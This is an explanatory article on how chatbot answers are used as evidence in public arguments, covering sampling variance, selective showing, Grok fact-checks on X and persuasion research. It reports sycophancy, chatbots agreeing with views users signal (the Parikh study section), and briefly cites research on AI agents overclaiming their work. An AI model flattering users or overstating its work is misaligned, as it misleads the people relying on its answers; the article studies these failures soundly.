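# Chatbot answers used as evidence in public argument

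## What a chatbot answer can be evidence of

A chatbot answer is the text that a language model generates in reply to a user's prompt. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, people have taken to sharing these answers during disagreements as screenshots, pasted paragraphs or links, much as they might once have consulted an encyclopedia. *appeal to aithority* (2025), a post on a programming blog, mentions a typical minor case in which people posted screenshots of a chatbot rating F#, a fairly obscure programming language, above its much more popular relative C#. The blogger, who also likes F#, objected that this is "not an argument."

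A screenshot of a chatbot's answer about programming languages is decent evidence that the chatbot produced those words at least once, for some user, after some prompt, but it is poor evidence about the languages themselves. How strongly the words support a conclusion about the world depends on how the chatbot came to produce them.

### Where an answer comes from

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. It takes all the text in front of it, computes a probability for each word or word-fragment that might come next, and picks one. The pick is partly random, a feature that engineers call sampling. The chosen word joins the text and the model goes again. An answer that happens to open with "Yes" continues from "Yes", so one early pick can decide the verdict. (Models that reason at length before replying make the decisive picks earlier, in the reasoning, but they still make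 them.)

A chatbot responds to more text than the user's question. The system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that the user does not normally see, comes first. The user's custom instructions follow. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, these can run to 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on most paid plans, and they apply immediately to every chat. Memory adds stored facts about the user and, if the setting is on, material from old conversations. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Using memory this way is harmless, but it is less so when the old conversations are full of complaints about a politician and the new question is whether that politician lied.

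Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how this sort of background affects a model's judgment. They wrote test messages in the voices of invented users, labelled in advance whether each claim deserved correction, and measured how often a model went along with a claim it should have challenged. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the matching user directly before the message raised that rate by 6.97 percentage points. A long analytical text with nothing personal in it lowered the rate slightly, so the added length does not explain the rise.

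A chatbot's answer also depends on earlier turns of the conversation and any web pages the chatbot looks up. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of chatbot conversations, includes 14,415 with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and 57% of those contain sources. X accounts for 40,624 of the references, over three times as many as Wikipedia. When Grok assesses a rumour circulating on X, its sources may therefore include posts repeating that rumour.

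### Why the same question gets different answers

Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly shows the effect of sampling. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from business journals was true or false. GPT-5 mini, the 2025 model, was right all ten times for 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times for 13.9%. For the remaining 13% or so, its answer changed between runs. Cicek told Washington State University's *AI gets a D* that in several cases "there were five true, five false."

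Stronger models with web search give more consistent answers. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 270 questions about digital security from real users to several models, ten times each, at the default settings an ordinary user would have. By their measure, which checks whether the key sentences of two replies support each other, GPT 5.5 was consistent on 97.0% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 on 94.4% and Claude 4.7 on 92.2%. But when asked whether HTTPS, which encrypts a web connection, makes a site safe, Claude listed two guarantees in one answer (encryption and a check on the site's domain) and insisted in another that encryption was the only one. Both answers had scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality.

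Those are factual questions, but many public arguments are about matters of judgment. Answers on these seem to vary more, though the studies measure variation differently, so a direct comparison is risky. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put moral questions about healthcare to 19 model configurations, ten times per condition, with replies on a five- or seven-point scale. A typical model gave its most common reply in 63% to 84% of the runs, depending on the question.

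All of that variation occurs with the same prompt. Changing the prompt changes the answers more, partly because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view the user appears to hold. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) gave 106 models twenty personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing between job offers, and allowed only yes or no answers. Parikh ran every item once for each option, so a model's own preference for a cat name like Luna cancels out. The models agreed 48% of the time when asked plainly, "Is Luna the better choice?" When the user first said "I've settled on Luna", agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

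Different hints of the wanted answer have different effects. Ending the sentence with "right?" made many newer models agree less than they did with the plain question, while "maybe?" made nearly all of them agree more than "right?" did. Parikh doubts that the newer models have learned to discount leading questions in general, since the same models are swayed by "I've settled on". A small difference in phrasing can therefore change the verdict a lot, and someone looking at another person's chatbot answer will find it hard to guess in which direction without seeing the phrasing.

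Daily Dot's *Girlfriend uses ChatGPT to form ‘well-constructed’ arguments during couple’s fights* quotes a man whose girlfriend would tell him during arguments that "chat gpt says you're insecure". He complained that "it's her formulating the prompts", so she gave the chatbot only her side.

### What an answer is supposed to prove

The girlfriend and the F# enthusiasts both offered a chatbot's answer as proof that a claim was true, which is the most common use. How strongly an answer supports a claim depends on how much more often the chatbot returns "true" for true claims than for false ones on that topic. People sensibly consult barometers, which don't understand rain, because they point to "rain" more often before rain than before sunshine. Stop Citing AI's campaign page *But ChatGPT Said…* therefore goes too far when it rejects this use outright on the ground that an answer is "a common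 combination of words, not a fact."

On some topics a chatbot's answer can't be good evidence, because nobody has the knowledge that the model would need. The F# blogger describes a language expert on Danish public radio who was asked an unanswerable question about the origin of a word, read out ChatGPT's reply and remarked that it sounded plausible. But a language model's replies nearly always sound plausible. An answer that cites good sources is better evidence, but its support then comes from the sources, which the person arguing could have cited directly.

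People also show an answer to prove that the model, or the company behind it, is biased. The answer is then evidence about the model rather than about the world, and the accuser has to establish that the model produced it. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of what users report about the chatbot, recounts a case in which ChatGPT said there was no documentation for the conservative side of an academic question, and this was taken as showing that it "was clearly biased". If documentation does exist, the reply was wrong, but bias is a tendency, and the model might make the same mistake about progressive positions just as often. To show a tendency, the accuser would have to ask the question many times and its mirror image as many times, without the account's memory or custom instructions. A single answer does show that the model *can* produce such a reply, which is sometimes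 all the accuser needs, for example against a company that has promised it never will.

People also use chatbot answers to argue that a third party got an idea from a chatbot. For example, a critic notices an odd passage in an official document, asks a chatbot to produce the same thing, gets something similar, and concludes that the officials must have used a chatbot too. This inference depends on how often the chatbot would produce the passage for someone who had never seen it and so could not steer towards it. It also depends on how likely the officials were to write the passage unaided, perhaps from a textbook that was also in the model's training data. The critic rarely knows either. Once the document is published, a chatbot with web search may also find it, or an article about it, and repeat the passage.

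A saved chatbot conversation is better evidence of where a claim came from than a resemblance between texts. *What did Elon change?* (2025), an analysis of Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok writes, found about 1,050 citations to conversations with Grok that users had published. In one of these conversations, the user first asks Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the politician Guy Verhofstadt, and a claim from the reply appears near the beginning of the article that cites it. The saved conversation also shows the prompt, so readers can see what sort of answer the user asked for.

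### How answers travel, and what drops off on the way

Much depends, then, on how much of the exchange reaches the audience. Answers travel in four forms.

A public reply may be the most complete record of a chatbot answer. On X, anyone can tag a chatbot in a post and ask whether another post is true, and the chatbot replies in the same thread. *Fact-check?* (Renault et al., 2026) counted 1,555,275 of these fact-check requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Anyone can see the prompt, the disputed post and the time, but not the system prompt or any private attempts the asker made beforehand. The asker's motive may also be unclear, since some people tag the bot to mock a poster and have no real doubt about the claim.

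A quotation provides the least evidence. The blog post *We Need to Talk About Botsplaining* (2025) criticizes strangers and colleagues who reply with "I put your question into ChatGPT, and here's what it said…". The audience gets the words without the model name and usually without the exact prompt, and cannot tell whether the person quoting trimmed them. In speech, the audience gets only a paraphrase, like the one about the insecure boyfriend.

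Screenshots look far more solid and often include the prompt, but the person taking one chooses where it starts. The F# blogger points out that earlier instructions pushing the model towards one side may lie just above the part shown. A screenshot also leaves out custom instructions and memory, and it may be fake.

A shared link is a web address, hosted by the chatbot's company, that displays a saved copy of the conversation. It is the best of the four at showing that the text came from the chatbot, but it may leave out context. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a user can limit a link to a single response, and that viewers never see the custom instructions behind the conversation.

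None of these forms has a place for the answers that the user got and decided not to publish.

### The arithmetic of selective showing

Selective showing means asking a chatbot several times, or in several ways, and publishing only the answer that helps one's argument. The published answer is genuine and shows no sign of the selection, but the selection changes how much it is worth as evidence.

Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that a model answers "true" for 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Someone asks it about a claim once, in neutral wording, having committed to publish whatever it answers, and it answers "true". That answer is modest evidence for the claim. It is about 2.7 times (0.80/0.30) as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so a reader who thought the claim was 50% likely to be true should now think it about 73% likely.

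Now let the same person ask up to five times and publish the best result. What the reader learns is only that at least one of the five came back "true". For a true claim the chance of that is one minus the chance of five "false" answers:

1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997

For a false claim it is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9997/0.832, or about 1.2, which raises a 50% probability only to about 55%. With ten tries the ratio would be 1.03, which is almost no evidence.

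The unpublished answers could even have pointed the other way. Suppose one of the five was "true" and four were "false". Someone who started at even odds and saw all five should put the odds that the claim is false at about 56 to 1. But the screenshot of the one "true" looks exactly like the screenshot from the honest single query.

The calculation assumes that the five answers are independent, like rolls of a die, but real answers are not. If each of the ten answers per hypothesis in Cicek and colleagues' experiment had had an independent 80% chance of being right, about 11% of the hypotheses would have been answered correctly all ten times and practically none incorrectly all ten times. The actual shares were 72.9% and 13.9%. A model mostly repeats its answers, including the wrong ones. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer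 model, Claude Opus 4.8, which judged 774 records of AI agents' work eight times each on identical input and gave the same judgment all eight times for 91.1% of them.

If a model always gives the same answer, a cheat gains nothing by asking five times, and the published "true" keeps its full 2.7 to 1. An honest person who reports five matching answers from such a model provides no more evidence than the first answer alone. Most cases will fall between 1.2 and 2.7, closer to 2.7 for plain factual questions and lower for questions where the model's answers vary.

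The invented 30% may also be too low for some models. Cicek and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini recognised only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses as unsupported, so it called roughly 84% of them true. Even if it had called every supported hypothesis true, a single honestly reported "true" from it could not have been worth more than 1/0.84, again about 1.2 to 1. That was a small, free model on a hard task (judging whether a published study had found a given effect), so the figure may not hold for other models or tasks. Still, the result shows that a model's habit of saying yes can weaken the evidence as much as a user asking five times.

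Rewording a question often changes a model's answer when asking it again does not. Researchers who use language models to analyse data are also tempted to reword their prompts until they get a result, a practice they call prompt-hacking. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares it with p-hacking, in which a scientist tries one analysis after another until a result reaches statistical significance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes researchers who get no effect from a prompt, then reword the instructions, adjust the settings and rerun until they find one. This need not be deliberate. In *Ronaldo's a poser!* (2025), a study of online forum arguments, the people debating got plenty of evidence from ChatGPT and used the parts that suited their side, as people do with any source.

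The remedies in that literature are unexciting but would work. Researchers can report how many prompts they tried and what the failures looked like, or publicly commit to their method before the model they will test exists, so that they can't tune the method to it. Someone who posts a screenshot to win an argument does neither, so readers have to guess how many attempts it took.

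## Asking Grok on X whether a post is true

X users often ask Grok for fact-checks in public, usually by posting "@grok is this true?" Grok normally answers within a minute or two. X introduced this feature in March 2025 and now limits the answers to paying subscribers at busy times. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a similar account on X.

Other people then quote the answer. The Quint's *Can We Depend on Grok or Perplexity to 'Fact-Check' Posts on X?* describes a user who defended a post with a screenshot of Grok's reply, after which somebody else put the question to Perplexity. Both treated a chatbot's verdict as proof about the post. The strength of that proof depends on how well Grok tells accurate posts from inaccurate ones. Researchers have been able to study this by collecting questions and answers in bulk, since both are public.

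### Who asks

The biggest collection, in *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), covers the English requests to Grok and Perplexity from 2025. The version that Rand announced in February 2026 has 1,671,841 requests, and the fifth and latest version, from September 2026, has 1,555,275. Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren cite the newer figure in *Fact-check?*, their study of requests from early 2026.

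In the February version, fact-check requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported from an earlier draft that 447,083 posts had asked Grok some form of "is this true", the most common message the bot received.

People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. The latest version of the paper still shows this split. A quoted verdict will therefore often come from the bot that the quoter's own side prefers. A survey experiment in the February version found that reactions to Grok's fact-checks divided by party when readers knew that Grok had written them.

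Users of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. Renault, Mosleh and Rand point out that professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters have found the same pattern, so bias in the bots is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, users chose which posts to ask about, and the posts people doubt may not be typical of either party.

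*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) uses a random sample of 169,137 prompts to Grok, with the replies, from the feature's first three months and in every language. Just under half of the prompts were in English. In the sample, 76.8% of users appear only once, which Bobek and colleagues take as a sign that many people try Grok and few use it intensively. But a random sample will include many regular users only once, so the true share of one-time users is presumably lower.

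### What the askers want

Of those prompts, 79.8% were replies within an existing thread, so people mostly call on Grok about something another user has posted. Bobek and colleagues had a language model sort the prompts by purpose. The largest group, 36.6%, asked for information. Another 17.8% asked whether something was true, 12.5% asked for Grok's view in a debate (for instance, on who was right), and 9.9% were jokes. The 17.8% is more than double the share that Renault, Mosleh and Rand reported. The two studies cover different months and languages and probably use different definitions of a fact-check request, so the difference doesn't show that either figure is wrong.

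People sometimes ask Grok "is this true?" rhetorically. Wack and Warren used a Claude model to read each request alongside the post it answered, and the model labelled 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question. Renault's group excluded a much smaller share, roughly 5% of answers, as humorous. The 24.4% figure is uncertain because the requests are nearly always worded the same way, so the model had to infer sarcasm from the post alone.

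Requests aimed at politicians look much less sincere. Paisana, Couraceiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *‘Grok, is this true?’*, read all 525 replies they could find that called on Grok under posts by Portuguese parties and their leaders before the May 2025 election. They classed only 12.8% as attempts to learn something. Almost half (47.2%) were innuendo, such as asking Grok to explain how a leader could still win votes after "all the revelations". Others asked Grok to give only the name of the politician in Portugal who lies most. They call one pattern "argumentation by proxy": the user words the prompt so that Grok makes the accusation, which seems to spare the user responsibility for it. The coders often disagreed about tone, so the exact shares are uncertain, but coding errors can't explain the gap between 12.8% and the three quarters of requests that Wack and Warren's model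 classed as sincere. Wack and Warren searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this", whereas the Portuguese study included any reply that called on Grok. Grok's answer to a plain question is therefore better evidence than its answer to a loaded one, and readers on X can scroll up to see which was asked.

### What Grok answers

Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of replies that tagged Grok with one of those phrases in January and February 2026, which gave them 47,899 requests. They excluded requests about posts that had since disappeared or were themselves replies, leaving 36,675. They recovered Grok's answer to 30,390 of these, and the Claude model sorted the answers into true, false, mixed and declined. Two people also sorted 100 answers. They often disagreed with the model about what counted as mixed, but when a person and the model both chose true or false, they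 chose the same one at least 95% of the time.

Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and called 51.4% of them true. When mixed and declined answers are included, it called 40.0% of posts true and 37.9% false. Excluding requests that the model had marked as insincere raises the 51.4% only slightly, to 53.2%.

People sometimes treat repeated "@grok is this true?" replies as evidence against a post. Indicator's *who gets grokked the most*, which introduces a public tracker of the posts that attract the most requests, calls a large number of them a good sign that a post may contain viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim. The signal is weak when judged by Grok's own verdicts. Wack and Warren found that 51.4% of the clear verdicts were "true" when they counted each post once, and 46.9% when they counted every request, because posts that Grok rated false drew somewhat more requests each.

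Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. When someone in an argument quotes an answer without a named source or link, their opponent has only Grok's claim to go on.

Because Grok's replies are public, people can also quote them selectively without asking anything themselves. When several users question the same post, Grok answers each of them, and Wack and Warren's data include 233 posts, out of 19,042, on which it answered both "true" and "false". Only posts with more than one verdict could get contradictory ones, and there were at most 4,530 of those, because Grok gave 23,572 verdicts in all. At least 5% of the posts with repeated verdicts therefore had contradictory ones. An arguer can quote whichever verdict suits them, although the others remain in the thread for an opponent to find.

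### How often the answer is right

Renault's group hired three professional fact-checkers to rate a sample of posts that both bots had already answered, and counted how often a bot's rating matched a fact-checker's. The sample size and the results changed between versions.

| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version (latest) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% (Grok-3) |
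| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

Bobek and colleagues cite the 54.5% as a reason to doubt Grok's accuracy, but the figure means little without the row below it. In the latest version, Grok matched a fact-checker almost as often as another fact-checker did. Grok may do this job about as well as a professional, or sorting disputed posts into true, false and uncertain may be so hard that the test can't separate a good judge from a mediocre one. The second explanation is difficult to rule out because experts agreed 59.3% of the time.

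Grok and Perplexity also rate some posts differently. In the February version, they gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false, so a person arguing about such a post could get either verdict by choosing which bot to ask. On the remaining third, at least one of them gave an in-between answer.

Wack and Warren ran a similar comparison on the 2026 data, giving 600 records to a Perplexity model with web search but not Grok's answers. Among the posts on which Perplexity reached a yes or no, it rated 149 accurate and 28 inaccurate where Grok had answered "true", and 36 accurate and 142 inaccurate where Grok had answered "false". If Perplexity were always right, a "true" from Grok would be wrong about one time in six. Since roughly half of the questioned posts were accurate to begin with, a "true" would multiply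 the odds that a post is accurate by about five, which would make Grok's reply decent evidence.

Perplexity is not always right, though, and the two bots can make the same mistake. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a false claim spread that flight-tracking data showed China sending cargo planes with military aid to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked 11 leading chatbots about the claim six days after it appeared, and six repeated it as fact. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X both wrongly confirmed it, so a user who checked one against the other would have become more confident in a false claim. Language models learn from much of the same text and search many of the same pages, so agreement between two bots is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses.

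NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often chatbots repeat false claims that are already in the news. In January 2026 the company put ten such claims to 11 chatbots, including Grok and Perplexity, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard picked claims that were actively spreading, which are harder than average but are also the ones people argue about.

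### Whether better evidence would fix it

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had already rated. Each model had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had given each claim. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek and dated from 2024 and early 2025. The study did not include Grok, and the models it tested are well behind those people use in late 2026.

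Working from memory, the ordinary models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the six ratings equally. The test is harsh because confusing "False" with "Pants on Fire" counts as an error. Models that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but did not help Google's Gemini models, which almost never cited a page.

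DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, which a search program had picked for their similarity to the claim. Scores rose by 233% on average, and the best of them went from 0.27 to 0.90. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* concludes that models need better evidence more than they need to be smarter.

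That lesson goes a little further than the experiment supports. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the article about the claim being tested was among the top six results 98% of the time, so the model mostly had to find the right summary and copy the rating. This shows that a chatbot can pass on a judgment people have already made, which is useful but is a different skill from judging a new post. PolitiFact's article would also have been stronger evidence to quote than the chatbot's answer. And a good fact-check doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will follow it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested newer models, including Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on false claims before and after its own checks appeared, and reported in August 2026 that several had repeated false claims.

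Breaking news is harder still, because for the first hours there may be no reliable account for a bot to find. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the June 2025 war and found inaccurate and conflicting verdicts from Grok. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reported more false claims by Grok. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), which covers a longer period of the same war, found more mixed results. Grok missed some manipulated material, but at other times it answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers. Wack and Warren found that only 5% of requests concern whether a picture or video is genuine, so errors about photographs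 can't account for much of Grok's overall record.

Indicator says Grok's assessments may be more right than wrong at scale, but strongly advises against relying on it for a single verdict about fast-moving news. Its accuracy can be high on average but poor on the day's biggest story, so the average is little help to a person in an argument who needs a single verdict.

### Grok beside Community Notes

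The case for asking Grok looks strongest next to Community Notes, the main alternative on X. Its volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes, and X displays a note only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Grok's answers lack this safeguard, but the safeguard makes notes appear more slowly and on fewer posts.

Bobek and colleagues found little overlap between the 69,157 posts on which users called Grok in spring 2025 and the posts that volunteers annotated through X's Community Notes. Only 4.9% of these 69,157 posts got any note, and raters found 18.8% of those notes helpful enough to display. The median wait for a helpful note was 21 hours. Grok's median reply time was 2.68 minutes from the request, and by early 2026 Wack and Warren measured 59 seconds.

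Their 2026 sample, which contains only requests to check a post, shows the same shortage. X displayed a note on 3.3% of the 29,294 questioned posts, and on 7.0% of those that Grok had rated false. NewsGuard found a similar rate using its own list of false claims about the 2026 midterm elections. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reported in October that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of those claims.

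Community Notes also cannot show readers that a doubted post is accurate. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes saying that the questioned posts were accurate, but X's rules allow the site to display only notes that call a post misleading. Professional fact-checkers seldom confirm claims either. Wack and Warren calculated from a database of 39 organisations that only 8% of their verdicts were "true". Half of Grok's clear verdicts were "true". Of the three, Grok may be the only one that answers in time to help a user whose accurate post is under attack.

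Wack and Warren regard this as a gap that platforms should fill, and they make a good case that the demand exists. Whether Grok fills it well depends on whether its "true" verdicts are right. X displayed 171 notes on posts that Grok had called true, and in 98 of them the volunteers said that the post's central claim was false. A Claude model sorted these notes, and nobody checked its sorting. When a note contradicts Grok, each side of an argument can cite one of X's own systems.

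The ratio of thirty answers per displayed note also overstates how much Grok's checking reaches other people. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, whereas a displayed note is visible to everyone who sees the post. Grok mostly informs the person who asked and a few other readers, unless someone shares a screenshot of the reply elsewhere.

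Another objection is that easy answers from Grok discourage people from doing the slower work of Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok's arrival to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the following three months, the numbers of note requests, contributors, written notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Renault, Mosleh and Rand noticed a drop too, though they don't claim that Grok caused it.

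Later evidence is less gloomy. Contributors wrote about 1.05 million notes in 2024 and 810,000 in 2025, according to Wack and Warren's yearly totals, and then 877,000 in the first nine months of 2026. The fall did not continue, and three months is a short period from which to project a trend. Some of the recovery may come from AI note writers, which X began to admit in September 2025. By January 2026, according to Indicator, they wrote about 18% of the notes that raters found helpful. Bobek and colleagues found that the number of Grok prompts under a post did not predict whether it would get a helpful note, which suggests that volunteers were neither following Grok's users to a post nor staying away because Grok had already answered.

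## Whether people treat chatbots as neutral judges

People who quote Grok in an argument usually hope that onlookers, if not the opponent, will accept it as an impartial referee. That hope combines three separate claims: that people believe chatbots, that they believe them because chatbots seem neutral, and that chatbots are neutral. A reader may accept a verdict because it lists good sources, even while thinking that the company behind the chatbot is partisan. An even-handed chatbot can also be a bad referee if it gets its facts wrong.

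### The machine heuristic

Researchers who expect people to defer to chatbots often cite the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine's judgment is more objective than a person's. S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Pennsylvania State University, proposed it in 2008 as part of a theory of why people find some online content credible. For instance, someone who learns that software picked a news story may reason that software has no politics and not question the choice. A robot icon or a chatbot's name can trigger this assumption, even in someone who hasn't thought much about machines.

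*Machine heuristic* (2024), which Sundar co-wrote, surveyed 1,129 people in three rounds and produced a seven-item scale of how strongly a person relies on the shortcut. It also found six groups of words that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Only one of the six is about fairness, so a person can score high on the scale because they see machines as expert, without necessarily seeing chatbots as neutral.

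Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, tested the heuristic on 233 people, who each read a tweet on the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Half of the tweets were accurate. Participants who scored high on the heuristic rated the source as more objective and less biased, but whether the profile was human or AI made no significant difference in the full sample. Only strong believers in the heuristic rated the two profiles differently, and this result came from an unplanned analysis. With about 58 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

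Other experiments suggest that people prefer a human source. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants evaluated arguments that carried different source labels. Among the 415 who correctly identified their label, arguments marked as human scored 3.90 on average, well above the control group's 3.02, while the AI label made little or no difference, with an average of 3.14. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that a probability sample of UK adults thought an article less accurate when it was labeled as AI-generated.

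Both of those results concern AI as an author, and a reader might distrust a machine's essay but still accept its ruling on someone else's post. But *Can ChatGPT change your mind?*, published in Tech Policy Press, found that in a conversation meant to correct beliefs, participants changed their beliefs more if they thought they were talking to a human expert, while thinking they were talking to ChatGPT neither helped nor hurt. If the heuristic were as strong as its reputation, the ChatGPT label should have made the conversation more persuasive.

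### How far chatbots change people's minds

People do change their minds after reading chatbot answers, though an influential early study seemed to show otherwise. DeVerna and colleagues published *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* in 2024. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, 2,159 participants in the randomised experiment judged political headlines, some with ChatGPT's fact-checks attached. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by humans did.

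The experiment did not find that chatbot fact-checks make people worse judges overall, but participants believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when ChatGPT gave an uncertain answer. So ChatGPT's answers influenced at least some participants, and part of the problem was the answers themselves. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites the study's figure that ChatGPT labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true.

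He and colleagues tested GPT 5.1, a newer model with live web search, and got a much larger response. In their first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. Participants then questioned one chatbot about four of the headlines and another about the other four, and rated each headline again. In the second experiment, 293 people chose one of the two chatbots and used it for all eight headlines. Each chatbot had to open with a verdict and cite at least three sources. The table gives the average change in trust.

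| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true. The chatbots were right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and the kind of headline, so they helped overall. The effects in the table may be somewhat inflated. Every participant had to consult the chatbot between rating a headline and rating it again, and no comparison group gave a second rating without a chatbot. Some people may have changed their rating because they sensed that the researchers expected it.

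He and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result differs from the 2024 one. The older ChatGPT had no web search, and the headlines in the 2024 study varied more in age. The 2024 participants looked at screenshots of ChatGPT's output, whereas the 2026 participants could ask as many questions as they liked. This last difference matters for public argument because the audience normally sees only a screenshot or a quotation.

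Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared conversation with bare answers. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, half of them on physics, then took advice on five of the 30 before answering again. They got the advice either in a chat of up to five minutes with an AI assistant or in a one-line hint that gave the assistant's answer. The chats persuaded people substantially more than the hints did. A screenshot that shows a chatbot's reasons falls somewhere between the two.

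Jones and colleagues also gave some participants an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each question, they soon became wary and followed this assistant 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that was always right. When they weren't told the answers, they followed the wrong assistant 48% of the time and the right one 38%, which the researchers treat as no real difference. Political arguments resemble the version without answers, since people rarely get an agreed result that would show which chatbot had misled them.

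In another of the experiments, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The gap may come from what the advisers wrote rather than from deference to machines, because the human advisers were other participants, who had less practice at explaining physics than a language model has.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand report a survey experiment with 1,592 US participants, which they preregistered by fixing their predictions and analysis in advance. Seeing fact-checks from two chatbots on X made participants' beliefs more accurate, with effects about as large as those of professional fact-checkers. For comparison, Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, describes an experiment with over 14,000 Americans in which fact-checkers' warning labels cut belief in false headlines by nearly 28%.

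### What people say about trusting chatbots

People say they trust chatbots much less than these experiments would suggest. Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* describes a 2025 survey question about what people do when they suspect that something important in online news is false. Press Gazette reported that 38% would go to a news source they trust, 14% to social media and 9% to an AI chatbot, and that younger people were more likely than others to choose a chatbot.

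The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. A fifth of respondents said they trust answers from AI chatbots, and 37% said they trust the news in general, Press Gazette reported. In the UK, only 6% trusted AI answers.

The surveys and the experiments don't contradict each other. The surveys measured trust in chatbots in general, and people who distrust chatbots can still find a particular answer convincing, especially if it gives reasons. Everyone in the experiments was also shown a chatbot's answer, which people who distrust chatbots would often not have looked at otherwise. But they can't avoid an answer that an opponent posts in reply to them, so the experiments may be the better guide to public arguments.

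### Whether seeming neutral is the reason

The best way to test whether chatbots persuade people because they seem neutral is to remove that impression and see how much persuasion remains. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) did this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* with 2,144 Americans, each of whom held at least one belief about economic policy that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to talk them out of the belief without saying anything untrue.

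Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning added true facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him beside a politician from that party. Another group read only that AI systems in general can be biased, and a control group read nothing.

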